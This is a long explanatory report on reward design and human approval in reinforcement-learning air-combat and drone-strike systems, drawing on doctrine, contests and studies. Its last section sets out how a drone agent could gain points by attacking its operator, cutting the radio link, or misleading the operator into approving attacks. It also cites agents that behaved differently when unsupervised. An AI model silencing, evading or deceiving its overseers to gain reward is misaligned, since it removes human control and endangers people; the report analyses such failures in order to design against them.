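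This works because the added terms cancel. Suppose γ is one and a mission goes from state A to B to C. The additions are Φ(B) − Φ(A) and Φ(C) − Φ(B), which sum to Φ(C) − Φ(A), so Φ(B) drops out. If the designer also sets Φ to zero at the end of every run, the total addition is −Φ(A), which the agent can't change because it depends only on where the run began. When γ is below one, the γ in the formula makes the discounted terms cancel in the same way. For the drone above, Φ could be minus the distance to the site. The drone would then gain reward as it approached the site and lose that reward as it flew away.

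The theorem is about the best possible policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Published designs also don't always meet the theorem's condition. Fu and Yang (2026), in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, trained an unarmed reconnaissance drone to reach a target area without being detected. They reward it in proportion to the distance it closes at each step and call this "potential-based", the usual name for shaping that meets the condition. But their formula omits γ, which they set to 0.99 in training. Compared with the correct term, theirs adds a penalty at every step equal to 1% of the points that the remaining distance would earn. This pushes the drone to arrive sooner, perhaps with slightly more exposure to the enemy. The effect may well be negligible, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

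Other designers ignore the condition on purpose. Pope and colleagues used shaping to give their agents different styles of fighting, which is possible only if the added terms change the best policy.

DeMay, White and colleagues, who ran the dogfight contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and built computer opponents for it, were more wary of shaping. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), they warned that it is prone to encourage behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game", and that it limits what an agent can discover because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They trained their own agents with curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with an easy task and moves to a harder one once it wins often enough.

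Imitation is another way to reduce the need for shaping. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of up to 100% from combining trial and error with copying from expert data, but the opponent only flew straight, weaved or circled.

### Penalties and hard constraints

An agent will break a rule if the reward for doing so is high enough to outweigh the penalty. If a site earns 100 points and crossing a border loses 30, the highest-scoring policy is to cross whenever there is no other way to reach the site. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points stops deliberate crossings, but the agent will still take a 5% risk of straying across, because the expected penalty is only 50 points.

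A hard constraint is a limit enforced outside the reward, so the agent cannot breach it however many points it would gain. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a simple one that lets the agent choose only actions a human pilot would be expected to carry out. This rules out some strange behaviour, but it restricts only single actions. A series of ordinary turns can still end in forbidden airspace, so a border also needs a check on the aircraft's position.

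Published air-combat work mostly uses penalties. Fu and Yang's drone can leave the mission area, but it loses points when it does. The dogfight contest had a "hard deck", an imaginary floor at 1,000 feet, and any aircraft that went below it lost the fight. Despite its name, the hard deck was a very large penalty and not a hard constraint, since nothing stopped the aircraft from descending through it. Lockheed Martin's team added a penalty that reached half its full value at 1,300 feet, so that its agents would learn to pull up in time.

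### RAND's agents against a SAM site

The study by Zhang and colleagues at RAND is the public work closest to the mission in Hamilton's story, because its agents attacked a SAM site with the help of a jammer or a decoy. But RAND wanted to find out whether AI could help planners develop and evaluate new ways of fighting, and was not preparing software to fly a drone.

The researchers found that pure reinforcement learning was prone to "learning collapse", in which an agent that has been improving suddenly gets much worse. They thought proximal policy optimisation was a partial solution, because it limits how much each round of training can change the agent's network.

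They also concluded that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, and that designers must take care to capture "risk and intent". This is hard with a decoy, which may do its job best by drawing a missile and being destroyed. A designer may miss the commander's intent by penalising the loss of a decoy as heavily as the loss of a fighter, which will probably make the decoy keep out of range, or by not penalising it at all, which will make agents treat decoys as having no value.

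In its summary of the findings, RAND does not mention civilians, rules of engagement or a human who can refuse an attack. It does say that trust in such algorithms will require more exhaustive testing and fundamental advances in verifying them. The study's missions were so simple that it is now useful mainly for these warnings.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Far more is publicly known about rewards for dogfighting. Pope and colleagues explain that DARPA started with dogfighting because pilots must master basic manoeuvres before moving on to missions such as suppressing air defences.

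In the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one gunfights. The final lasted three days in August 2020. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won all five fights against "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributed those five wins to "aggressive and precise maneuvers".

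An aircraft did damage continuously, without firing individual rounds, whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the attacker's nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d was the distance in feet, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet.

This rule rewards accuracy. At 3,000 feet, one degree off the centre line is about 52 feet. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,500 feet per second cross the whole scoring zone in about 1.7 seconds. An agent that receives the exact position and speed of both aircraft 50 times a second can hold its aim for that long, but a pilot with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset would find that very hard. DeMay and colleagues acknowledged that the winning agents had some unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information.

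Heron does not appear to have published its reward function, but Lockheed Martin's team published theirs in full. They trained three policies and a fourth that switched between them ten times a second. One of the three, called "control zone", earned points for getting behind the opponent with its nose pointing at the opponent's tail. For the other two, the "shooters", the team replaced this reward with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose was pointing. The shooters learned to attack from every side, including head on.

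The two shooters differed mainly in their reward for a firing position. The aggressive shooter's reward was twice as large at 1,000 feet as at 2,900 feet, while the conservative shooter's was the same at any range. As a result, the aggressive shooter took the shots that did most damage, even when they left it open to a counter-attack, and the conservative one tended to hold its position and score slowly. The reward's effect is harder to isolate when comparing the shooters with the control-zone policy, because the team also gave them different starting positions.

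A former pilot and an Air Force officer judged these policies by watching only a few recorded fights, and the team revised the rewards until the behaviour seemed right. The final reward values therefore depend a good deal on the two experts' judgement. Each policy took up to a month to train, so the team cannot have tried many versions.

### High scores that defeat the purpose

Specification gaming means scoring well while defeating the purpose of the task. Heron's head-on attacks are the best-known possible example in air combat. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the agent turned straight at its opponent in every fight, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack face to face. These limits prevent accidents,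 but they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

Pope and colleagues list two ways for an aircraft to lose in the contest's simulator, being shot down or flying below the hard deck (the minimum permitted altitude). If that list is complete, the simulator did not penalise collisions or damage from debris, so training there gave an agent no incentive to keep its distance to avoid them.

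Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the contest was for. DARPA wanted to know whether an AI could learn to dogfight, and Heron's agent won under rules that applied equally to everyone. The result is a much weaker source of tactics for real aircraft, because the scoring left out a consequence that real pilots have to consider. *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (The Next Web, 2020) quotes another concern from Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA. He said the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. Such an artifact would be a fault in the simulator, not the scoring, and Javorsek did not identify one.

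An agent also won if its opponent dropped below the hard deck, set at 1,000 feet, even if the agent had not hit anything. Pope and colleagues report that an opponent could force their agent below the deck many times, which showed them that they needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. Driving an enemy into the ground is a real way to win a dogfight, but an agent that relied on the 1,000-foot limit would not defeat a real opponent that kept flying below it.

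The Lockheed Martin team had trained each of the three policies to avoid the deck, but they also gave the switching policy its own deck penalty, in case it learned risky combinations that took the aircraft too low. They do not report that this happened. The precaution still makes sense for any agent built from parts, because testing the safety of each part reveals little about what happens when the agent switches between them.

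Some failures that look like gaming are caused by missing information. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated aircraft that had to fly past enemy missile zones with an out-of-date map of them. In some runs the agent entered a zone because its sensor had not picked up the change. A heavier penalty might have made the agent more cautious in general, but would not have supplied the zone's location. An agent that detects the zone and enters it for the points gets the same score, so testers need to check what the agent had detected before deciding whether to change the reward or the sensor.

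### Recent published rewards

Most recent papers are still about aircraft fighting other aircraft. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) defines its subject as air-to-air engagements, which excludes attacks on SAM sites.

Of the 2026 papers, Fu and Yang's study of the reconnaissance drone comes closest to simulating a flight through defended airspace, although the enemies are other drones. The drone earns points for getting closer to the target, with a large bonus on arrival. It loses points for coming within an enemy's detection range, leaving the mission area, or staying under attack for longer than a set time. Fu and Yang trained three agents with different mixtures of these rewards and penalties, including a navigation agent that ignored threats. At each step, the agent that estimates the largest advantage for its preferred action controls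 the drone.

This arrangement has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. Each agent measures advantage in the points of its own reward, so the advantages being compared may be on different scales. An agent could take control more often than it should just because its rewards are larger.

In tests, the combined system reached its target in 88% of runs, compared with 64% for a standard learning method. Enemies detected it an average of 0.24 times per run, compared with 1.56 for the standard method. The paper reports 50 runs per method, which would put the margin of error on the 88% at about nine percentage points either way. But two of the other methods have success rates of 69% and 77%, which are impossible with exactly 50 runs because each run counts for two percentage points. The precise numbers therefore need checking, though the ranking may be right.

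*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) is unusual in giving the reward weights for a policy that flew on a real aircraft. The largest weight, 2.0, is on the penalty for a high angle of attack, which can make a wing stall. The penalties for jerky control and for letting the target leave the camera's view have weights of 1.5 each, and the bonus for an interception has a weight of 0.5. The weights alone don't show which term mattered most, because each multiplies a quantity that may be large or small.

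One way to check that no single objective dominated the others is to add up each reward term separately over a run. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) does this for an agent that learned to dodge missiles. In that run, the missile passed about 20 metres away and the aircraft stayed below 6 g. This is a success only if the simulated warhead cannot kill at 20 metres, which is an assumption made by whoever built the simulator.

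| Published design | Simulated task | Terms in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | One-on-one gunfight | Aim, position behind the opponent, closing speed, firing positions for each side, low altitude, getting too close from behind |
| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* | Combat beyond visual range | Victory or defeat, aim and distance, incoming missiles |
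| Fu and Yang | Unarmed reconnaissance | Progress and arrival, detection by enemies, leaving the area, too long under attack |
| *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* | Interception of a moving target | Progress, interception, camera view, rotation, smooth control, angle of attack |
| *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* | Missile evasion | Distance from the missile, rate of change of its bearing, pitch, roll, g-load |

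None of these five rewards has a term for a human's refusal, harm to civilians or rules of engagement. The nearest things to a rule are limits on airspace, such as the hard deck and Fu and Yang's boundary. Most of the agents could not have taken refusals, civilians or rules of engagement into account anyway, because nothing in their input described them. Li and colleagues' dogfighting agent, for example, received 13 numbers, all about the two aircraft and the missile.

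These omissions are reasonable in research on two aircraft alone, with nobody to protect and no operator to consult. But an agent that has never lost points for hitting the wrong target has had no chance to learn to avoid such mistakes.

### Operational programmes

Very little is public about the rewards used in programmes meant to produce usable weapons. No reward function for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft appears to be public, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the aircraft's software is learned and how much follows rules written by engineers.

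Autonomous software is not necessarily trained with points. Golden Horde's bombs chose between plays that people had written in advance, so specification gaming in the sense used here could not arise, although a badly written play could still do harm. Have Remy flew trained agents on a modified F-16, but it was a test project on evading missiles. Pope and colleagues wrote that autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service were still limited to deterministic, rule-based methods, which they attributed to a general lack of trust in AI. Their account is several years old and does not cover classified work.

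After the dogfight contest, DARPA planned to move learned agents from simulation to small drones and then to full-size F-16s, according to DeMay and colleagues. An air force could use such an agent for basic manoeuvres and leave target selection to ordinary rules or to a person. Readers therefore can't tell from a report that a drone "uses AI" whether any part of it was ever rewarded for destroying a target.

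## Where a human approves the attack

In Hamilton's story, a human operator gave the final yes or no to each attack. Hamilton didn't say how long the operator had to answer, what the operator could see, or what the drone did if no answer came, all of which determine how much control the operator had.

### One engagement from detection to abort

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of the joint targeting manual, explains what each step must produce.

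Suppose a drone picks up a radar signal from 40 km away. Its software compares the signal with a library of known radars and reports a 92% match with the tracking radar of a SAM site (both numbers are invented). In the fix step, the drone points its other sensors at the source until it has a positive identification and a location precise enough for an attack. It then has to keep track of the source, because if it loses it, it must repeat the fix and possibly the search.

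The human decides at the target step. The drone nominates the radar by sending the operator a message with evidence chosen by the designers, which might include the signal match, the likely error in the location, a camera image, the distance to the nearest protected building and the time left before the radar moves. According to the manual, validating a target means checking it against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement and any other restrictions. Someone must also estimate the collateral damage. An operator who sees only a red symbol and "92%" can do almost none of this.

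If the operator approves the attack, the order still has to reach the drone. The manual requires that those attacking the target receive and understand the order. Software can't understand an order as a pilot does, but testers can check that the drone sends back the right coordinates before it releases a weapon.

Checks on the target's identity continue during the attack, so the operator may want to withdraw approval. The American HARM, an anti-radiation missile, can't receive commands after launch, but some guided bombs can be diverted by radio. For example, such a bomb might take 50 seconds to reach the site and be impossible to divert in the last five. If a bus drives up just after release, the image takes 15 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 20 seconds to react, and the abort command takes two seconds to reach the bomb. The command arrives 37 seconds after release, eight seconds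 before the cutoff. If the bomb's flight lasts only 35 seconds, the command arrives two seconds after the explosion.

The person who approves the attack also varies. An edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that predates its May 2026 revision gives the weapon's operator authority over planned targets once commanders have approved the mission. A SAM radar that switches on unexpectedly falls under dynamic targeting, which covers targets outside the day's plan. For these targets, the joint force commander decides who is responsible. If the aircraft that finds the target can also attack it, the last steps may not need "a lengthy coordination and approval process".

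The doctrine's example of such an aircraft is an armed, remotely piloted aircraft whose crew can check the target themselves. A drone flown by an AI agent might fit the same wording with far less human checking, though nothing public shows that the Air Force has read it that way. The detailed procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which the services do not release publicly.

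### What silence means

Under approval by consent, the system fires only if a human says yes, while under approval by exception it fires unless a human says no in time. The two work almost identically as long as the link works and an attentive operator answers every target nomination.

| Event | Approval by consent | Approval by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Operator says yes | Fires | Fires |
| Operator says no | Holds | Holds, if the no arrives in time |
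| No answer by the deadline | Holds | Fires |
| Link fails before any answer | Holds | Fires, unless a separate rule cancels the attack when the link fails |
| Link fails after a yes | Fires, unless the yes has expired | Fires, unless a separate rule cancels the attack when the link fails |

Suppose eight nominations arrive together, the operator needs 20 seconds to check each one, and the deadline is 30 seconds. The operator can check only one in time. Under consent, the drones hold fire on the other seven, and some of those radars may escape or shoot down an aircraft. Under exception, the drones attack all seven without a human check. If one nomination in 20 is wrong, an average of 0.35 of those seven attacks will be wrong.

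A lost link matters especially in SEAD because the defenders have a strong reason to jam it. If the drones need a human's consent to attack, jamming protects the missile site. If they work by exception, attacking unless a human vetoes it, jamming removes the veto and the attack goes ahead. That gives the defenders less reason to jam, but nobody can stop a mistake once the link is lost. Designers can make a drone hold fire or fly home when it loses contact, but jamming then protects the site again.

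Links can also fail in only one direction. An operator may reject an attack and believe it is cancelled, even though the drone never received the rejection. A test should therefore record when the operator sent each answer, whether and when the drone received it, and what the drone did next.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2002). Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones manually, by consent or by exception. For some participants, the researchers secretly made the software's advice wrong 5% of the time. People performed clearly better by consent than manually or by exception. The study is small and old, but it is evidence against the assumption that requiring human approval must make a team perform worse.

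According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. In these weapons, the difference between the two modes may be only a setting. Tests that require human approval for an attack reveal little about how such a weapon behaves when no approval is required.

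### Approving a target or an area

An operator can approve an attack on one radar at one location, or attacks on any radar of a certain type inside a 20-kilometre square between 14:00 and 14:30. In both cases a human gives approval, but in the second the drone picks the individual targets later, and the operator may never see them.

Approval for an area covers every identification the drone makes there. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in ten independent identifications is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). The situation can also change in the half hour after approval, for instance if a civilian convoy parks beside the radar.

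Outlook India, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that human operators directed a Russian drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, and that its software then appears to have picked out a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. By contrast, Ukraine's defence ministry says that an operator of its own new interceptor drones selects the incoming aircraft and orders the attack before the software takes over.

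Outlook India also points out that resistance to jamming doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon. A drone that loses its radio and satellite signals can still navigate by camera to a target a human has already approved, but it can't request approval for a new one.

### Testing the person who approves

A scripted operator in a constructive simulation is better if it responds after a random delay and sometimes gives a wrong answer or none, instead of always answering correctly after a fixed delay. Testers can use such a script to check, over millions of runs, that the drone holds fire when it should. To measure how often people make mistakes, they need trained operators with a realistic screen and a realistic amount of other work.

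Testers should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. If software nominates 100 targets and 98 are correct, an operator who approves all 100 without looking is right 98% of the time but catches neither mistake. Testers therefore have to plant false nominations, such as a decoy or a radar beside a school. They need many of them, because an operator who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true wrong-approval rate as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). But if testers plant too many, operators become more suspicious than they would be in a war.

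Results for decision time should include the slowest answers, since an average of eight seconds may hide a few that missed the deadline. Researchers usually measure workload with questionnaires, sometimes together with heart rate or eye movements. The useful measures for aborts are whether the weapon stopped and how long it took to stop after the operator pressed the button.

### The DASH trials

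The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that began in April 2025, is the US Air Force's best-documented recent work on people and AI making targeting decisions together. In sprints of about two weeks, companies and a team of Air Force programmers write AI tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated fight.

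The DASH 2 experiment in July 2025 covered only the decision of which weapon to use against a target that somebody had already identified. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an account by the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reports that the AI tools answered in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

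The published figures are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the series, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave times of eight seconds for the machine and 16 minutes for the humans in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, which makes the machine 120 times faster. He also said that the machine produced ten options to the humans' three, which is far short of 30 times as many. They may have been describing different tools or runs. The software was much faster in all the accounts, but the exact ratio is unclear.

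Claude also said the options weren't always viable, and gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, an operator who accepts recommendations without checking them would accept an invalid one about three times in ten, unless the tool ranks valid options above invalid ones.

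DASH 3, held in September 2025, required whole plans, including routes, timing and support such as air-defence suppression. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover such a scenario. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. In DASH 2, a tool had failed when cloud covered a target, and it isn't clear that DASH 3 tested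 for this.

A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked a tool that identified possible targets, one that matched weapons to them and one that produced plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia said that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. In July 2026, another DASH added rules of engagement that changed during the fight, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That is a much better test of judgement, but the Air Force gave no numbers to support its claim that the tools freed up operators' attention.

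None of these accounts reports how often an operator accepted a bad recommendation or rejected a good one. The trials mainly measured how fast people and machines produce options, so they are weak evidence of how well a person would judge which of a drone's proposed targets to approve.

### Trust and automation bias

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which ran the AlphaDogfight contest, has tried to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight. In a March 2021 update, the agency described tests in an L-29 jet at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as an AI directed, so the pilot in the back would feel that the AI was flying. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses, and researchers looked at how often this pilot checked on the aircraft instead of working on a separate battle-management task. DARPA did not include trust scores in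 the update.

A pilot who rarely looks up probably trusts the AI, but is also less likely to notice when it makes a mistake. Pilots can also trust an AI too little. The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Air Force accounts of DASH tend to treat growing trust as a success, but for someone approving attacks, more trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

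Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

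Trained officers should do better than students, but it is uncertain how much better. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The results support training, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of incoming missiles or a waiting commander.

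### The Patriot losses of 2003

The American Patriot system defends against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although human crews were supervising both batteries.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's electronic query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, followed the rules for self-defence and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad and that the crew had trained on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought that if the crew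 had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The system required human approval that night, and the crew gave it. But they had little to base their decision on except the computer's classification, so their approval added almost no independent check.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and readied their launchers without intending to fire. The crew thought they still had to decide whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

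A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended that operators be more involved and have more control. It also credited the system with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. People may have too little time to respond to a heavy missile attack manually.

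False alarms mattered so much because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a Patriot had observed all of them and mistaken one in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles alongside nine real ones. A crew that had practised mainly against real attacks would have had no reason to expect so many of the reports to be false.

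### What the 2026 doctrine foresees

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require the military to adopt completely autonomous systems.

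A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Military commanders make a similar point in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the attack.

The two statements can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter describes a possible future. The official's wording also does not specify which decisions are critical. If releasing a weapon is one of them and a human must say yes each time, that is approval by consent. "Human monitoring" is vaguer and would also fit approval by exception. The reported passages do not cover what happens when the human doesn't answer, so they do not show that the doctrine already authorises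 drones to fire without an answer.

The document also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. Bloomberg reports that it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

The U.S. Air Force revised its own targeting doctrine on 1 May. Its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions taken from the joint manual, changes to dynamic targeting and new requirements on civilian harm. That summary doesn't mention AI in targeting, so it doesn't show whether the Air Force has adopted the passage on AI initiating actions.

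### Speed and judgement

The case for faster approval is strong in SEAD because a radar crew may transmit for 20 seconds and then drive away, and a site that escapes can shoot down the next aircraft. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the official reason for these experiments is that American forces must decide faster than any adversary. People also make mistakes when they work slowly. In DASH 3, they took 19 minutes and more than half of their plans still failed.

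However, a quick approval may involve very little thought. A DASH 2 tool that produced 6,000 solutions in an hour would leave the operator 0.6 seconds to look at each. Nobody would read them all, so the operator sees the top of a list that the software has ranked. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum time for review, and neither does the law. CNN reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the kill chain.

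The 2018 manual's partial solution for urgent targets is to do as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. Planners can spend days working out which radars matter, where the hospitals are and how much risk to accept, so that the operator only has to confirm that the target matches. This works well when the situation stays as the planners expected, but if a bus has since stopped beside the radar, somebody still has to notice in time to stop the attack.

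Faster software could give people more time for such checks, if commanders used it that way. If a tool cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, the operator could spend some of the other 18 looking at the evidence. Sochia's team at MASH seems to have used the time it saved to complete more tasks. Five or six tasks in 50 minutes to an hour leaves roughly ten minutes for each, including any checking.

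## When a human refusal costs the software reward

Suppose a drone's agent finds ten SAM sites in a simulated mission and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. If the operator refuses three of the attacks and the agent obeys, it earns 70 points instead of 100.

The agent can recover those 30 points only if the operator's silence counts as approval. It does under approval by exception, so an agent that silences the operator before the first attack receives no refusals, carries out all ten attacks and earns 100. Under approval by consent, enforced so that the aircraft cannot release a weapon without a yes, the same agent earns 0. If it waited for seven approvals before silencing the operator, it would earn 70, the same as for obeying.

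The gain of 30 assumes that silencing the operator uses no missiles and always works. If the drone has only ten missiles and spends one on the operator, it can destroy nine sites for 90 points, a gain of 20. If the attempt uses no missile but failure ends the mission with no points, it has to succeed more than 70% of the time for the drone to score more on average than it would by obeying.

### What the 2023 story needs

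Hamilton's story makes sense only if a refusal stopped an attack and the drone could proceed if the operator said nothing. He said that a human gave the final yes or no, which sounds like approval by consent, but if consent had been enforced, the drone would have needed the operator's approval to fire at the operator. A drone that was free to ignore refusals could have destroyed all ten sites without attacking anyone on its own side.

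The agent also needs an action that stops the operator's refusals. Even if the drone can attack the operator or the communications tower, destroying them stops the refusals only if the simulation's builder programmed it to, and a builder can easily leave this out. If a separate piece of code generates the refusals, they will keep arriving after the drone has bombed the operator's position, and the agent will gain nothing from the attack.

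Finally, the agent can learn to silence the operator only if it happens to do so during training. Suppose an untrained agent picks its first target at random from twelve objects: the ten sites, the operator and the tower. It will start with the operator in one run out of twelve, or about 8,300 times in 100,000 runs. Those runs will tend to score higher because no refusals follow, so the agent would probably learn the behaviour quickly. But if silencing the operator takes 20 correct choices in a row, with five options each time, random behaviour will produce the sequence about once in 95 trillion runs. Reward shaping that draws the drone towards missile sites would make the sequence even rarer.

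### Changing the points

The table shows what the agent earns under each remedy, depending on how it behaves. In every row except the last, approval is by exception. In the middle columns, the agent silences the operator before the first attack.

| Design | Obey | Attack the operator | Cut the radio link | Mislead the operator into approving all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
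| Penalty of 20 for harming the operator | 70 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty of 50 for harming the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Points only for approved attacks | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Compensation of 10 for each refusal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Release lock that enforces consent | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A penalty of 20 is too small because the software still earns 80 by attacking the operator. The penalty has to exceed the 30 points lost to the refusals, so 50 is enough here. But if the operator refuses six sites instead of three, the software earns 40 by obeying and 50 by attacking the operator. A penalty of 50 therefore fails on the missions where the operator intervenes most, such as an attack on missile sites in a city.

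The larger penalty also leaves the radio link unprotected. The drone still earns 100 points if it cuts the link, as it does in Hamilton's story by attacking the communications tower. The designer can add a penalty for hitting the tower, but the drone might also lose contact by flying behind a hill. A penalty for any loss of contact would cover both cases. It would also deduct points whenever the enemy jammed the link, so training would push the drone away from jammed areas, which are often where the missile sites are.

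If the agent earns points only for approved attacks, it gains nothing by silencing the operator. However, it can still earn 30 extra points by getting the operator to approve the three sites that should be refused. If it chooses the camera angle, for example, training will favour angles that leave the hospital out of the picture because they lead to more approvals, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

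No published air-defence suppression test appears to have checked whether software would mislead its operator to gain reward, but simpler agents have done something similar. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on small grid-based problems. In one problem, the agent was meant to water tomatoes, but both algorithms learned to alter their own observations instead. In another, the agent lost points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor was present, and both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was absent. A penalty for misleading an operator would have the same weakness if it applied only when somebody noticed.

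### Paying the agent for a refusal

Compensation gives the agent the same number of points for an attack the operator refuses as for one it carries out. An agent that obeys then gets 70 points for the destroyed sites and 30 for the refusals, the same 100 it would get by silencing the operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) traces these "compensatory rewards" to a 2015 proposal by Armstrong. The GreaterWrong wiki article *Interruptibility* describes a version in which the training program updates the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

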